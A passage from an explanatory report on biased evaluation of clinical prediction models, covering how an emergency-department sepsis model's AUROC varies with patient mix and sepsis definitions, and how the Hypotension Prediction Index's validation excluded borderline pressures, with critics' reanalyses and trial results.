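An AUROC measures how often a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. About 70% of the patients without sepsis had gone home from the emergency department, so most of the comparisons behind the 0.89 were between someone with sepsis and someone well enough to leave. Nearly three quarters of the sepsis cases were among patients admitted from the emergency department, and the model was much worse at telling which of those patients had sepsis.

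Here the sepsis results are closer to the pattern in this report's other cases, because many easy cases raise the average. The AUROC was also lower for patients whom nurses rated more urgent on arrival, falling from 0.95 for less urgent patients to 0.74 for those who needed immediate care. But this doesn't show that the model misses the most severe sepsis. In the most urgent group, patients without sepsis are also very ill, so they are harder to tell apart from those with it. A model can give every patient with severe sepsis a high score and still have a low AUROC in this group if it also gives high scores to patients without sepsis.

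Dutta and colleagues also checked predictions made before treatment. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they removed predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. The study dated Sepsis-3 cases from the culture or the antibiotics, so there were probably few such predictions to remove, which weakens this evidence. When the researchers kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that this restriction also changed the mix of patients.

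The result also depended on the definition of sepsis. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition US authorities use to judge hospital quality and 0.85 under the one they use for surveillance. None of these definitions necessarily marks the moment when a warning would be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At three of the four sites in the study by Wong and colleagues, the typical correct alert came between about two and seven hours before onset. If the patients at those sites were like the eight in the survey, many of the alerts would have come after an attentive doctor would have started treatment.

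### Comparison cases without borderline blood pressures

Anaesthetists try to prevent low blood pressure during surgery because it can deprive the kidneys and other organs of blood. The medical device company Edwards Lifesciences developed the Hypotension Prediction Index, which analyses the pressure wave of each heartbeat and gives a score from 0 to 100. A high score is a prediction that mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, will soon fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

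Hatib and colleagues, a company-led team, introduced the index in 2018. HealthDay (2018) reported that they developed it on 1,334 patient records with 25,461 episodes of low pressure and validated it on another 204 records with 1,923 episodes. They chose 23 features of the pressure wave for a logistic regression, from more than 2.6 million candidates. According to the review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the AUROC was 0.95 fifteen minutes before an episode and 0.97 five minutes before. The team left out episodes that clinicians had caused, for example by clamping a blood vessel or moving the patient. Such drops in pressure can be sudden, and the earlier pressure wave may show no sign of them.

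Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, found the published ROC curve odd because, at one threshold, the index predicted more than 60% of episodes of low blood pressure five minutes ahead with almost no false alarms. In an editorial on their article, Wijeysundera (2022) also considered such accuracy unlikely, because blood loss, the surgeon's movements and anaesthetic drugs can all lower blood pressure.

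Enevoldsen and Vistisen traced the result to the way Hatib and colleagues had chosen the cases. Positive cases were readings taken 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was at the time, while negative cases were the midpoints of 30-minute periods in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. Any reading below 75 in the data was therefore a positive case. A rule that sounded an alarm at every such reading would never give a false alarm in this test, although many real patients stay at 70 mmHg without dropping below 65.

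A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose pressure readings follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, centred on 72 before an episode and on 82 at other times. An alarm sounds whenever the pressure is below 75. Now remove all the negative cases below 75:

| | All cases | Without negative cases below 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62% | 62% |
| Specificity | 76% | 100% |
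| AUROC of the pressure reading | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Both columns use the same alarm rule and the same patients with episodes. If an episode followed 10% of all readings, only about 22% of the alarms would be correct in practice, but the test on the right would contain no false alarms.

Leaving borderline pressures out of the comparison cases made the index look better, because it removed the patients most likely to cause false alarms. Selection in the weather tests has the opposite effect, because scoring only observed record-breaking events makes a conditional-mean forecast look worse than it is, an example of the forecaster's dilemma. As with the original sepsis model, the critics mainly doubt the index's general skill. Their analysis does not show that the index predicts ordinary falls in pressure well and extreme ones badly.

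The same selection may also have affected what the index learned. In the training data, an episode always followed a pressure below 75, so the other features could only make the prediction worse at those pressures. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, argue that the index may have learned almost only from the current pressure, which the monitor already displays. The algorithm is secret, so outsiders cannot inspect its weights.

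### The developers' reply and simpler alarms

The original 2018 paper argued that leaving out outcomes between 65 and 75 mmHg was not an important limitation. If the index sounds an alarm and the pressure then falls to 68 mmHg, the warning was technically false but might still have been useful. Critics reply that such alarms could lead doctors to give patients unnecessary drugs or fluids.

In *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index*, Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the original validation excluded a "grey zone", and say that tests of algorithms in clinical use should reflect real-world data. They therefore reanalysed nine earlier studies with two different methods. Such a reanalysis can correct a biased test, but it cannot change what the index learned from the original training cases. Four of the ten authors, including Hatib, worked for Edwards.

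A fair test also has to show that the index adds something to the pressure reading. Of the eight later validation studies that Enevoldsen and Vistisen found, only one compared the two, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the index and 0.81 for the current pressure. This is the best evidence for the index, and Edwards Lifesciences' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software* also claims that the index is superior. But in that comparison, the index's ROC curve again showed the suspiciously high specificity, while the pressure curve did not. The study's description of its methods was too brief to explain why.

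Another of the eight studies took its readings five to seven minutes before both kinds of event, which avoids the bias. The index's AUROC was 0.77, but the study covered only 77 episodes and did not compare the index with the pressure reading.

A different group tried a much simpler predictor that extends a straight line through the current pressure and the pressure a minute earlier. When cases were selected in a similar way to the 2018 paper, its AUROC was 0.93 for episodes two minutes ahead, but without that selection it did no better than the current pressure alone. A very simple method can therefore score above 0.9 on such a test. This doesn't prove that the index is equivalent to a straight line, because predicting two minutes ahead is much easier than predicting fifteen.

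Enevoldsen and Vistisen propose measuring how often low pressure follows an alarm within, say, three to ten minutes, and how often an alarm precedes an episode. Two of the eight studies did start from the alarms, and in one of them, 80% of alarms at a score of 85 were followed by an episode within 20 minutes. But neither tested how often an episode follows a simple alarm set at, for example, 72 mmHg.

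### What happened when anaesthetists used the index

Randomised trials test whether patients do better when anaesthetists use the index, which is separate from whether it predicts well. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues, 2021) compared treatment guided by the index with standard care in 99 patients. The main measure combined how far and how long blood pressure was below 65 mmHg, averaged over the operation. The median was 0.50 mmHg with standard care and 0.16 mmHg with the index. But patients in the index group spent more time with high blood pressure, a possible sign of overtreatment.

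A trial of alerts in 214 patients found no reduction in low blood pressure. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* reports that the trial's authors suggested anaesthetists may not have acted on them because the warnings were short, the treatment instructions were complex, or the anaesthetists ignored the alerts.

The largest of these trials measured complications instead. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomised patients at 28 hospitals and analysed results from 917. In the index group, a score above 80 prompted treatment with fluids or drugs. In the other group, anaesthetists could use any monitoring method except the index.

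| Outcome | Index | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Chance could explain all of the differences. The result for kidney injury is compatible with anything from a reduction of almost half to an increase of almost half, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The trial did not record blood pressure during surgery or how closely anaesthetists followed the instructions. The index may have failed to reduce low pressure, or it may have reduced it without protecting the kidneys. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which treatment guided by the index reduced the time each patient spent with low pressure by about ten minutes, and they say it is unclear whether preventing low pressure improves recovery.

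Even a clear reduction would not show that the index gives earlier warning than the pressure reading. Enevoldsen and Vistisen point out that an alarm might work simply by making anaesthetists pay closer attention to blood pressure, and that an ordinary alarm set at 75 mmHg might do the same. To find out, a trial would have to give both groups the same treatment instructions and the same number of alarms, with the index triggering them in one group and the pressure reading in the other.
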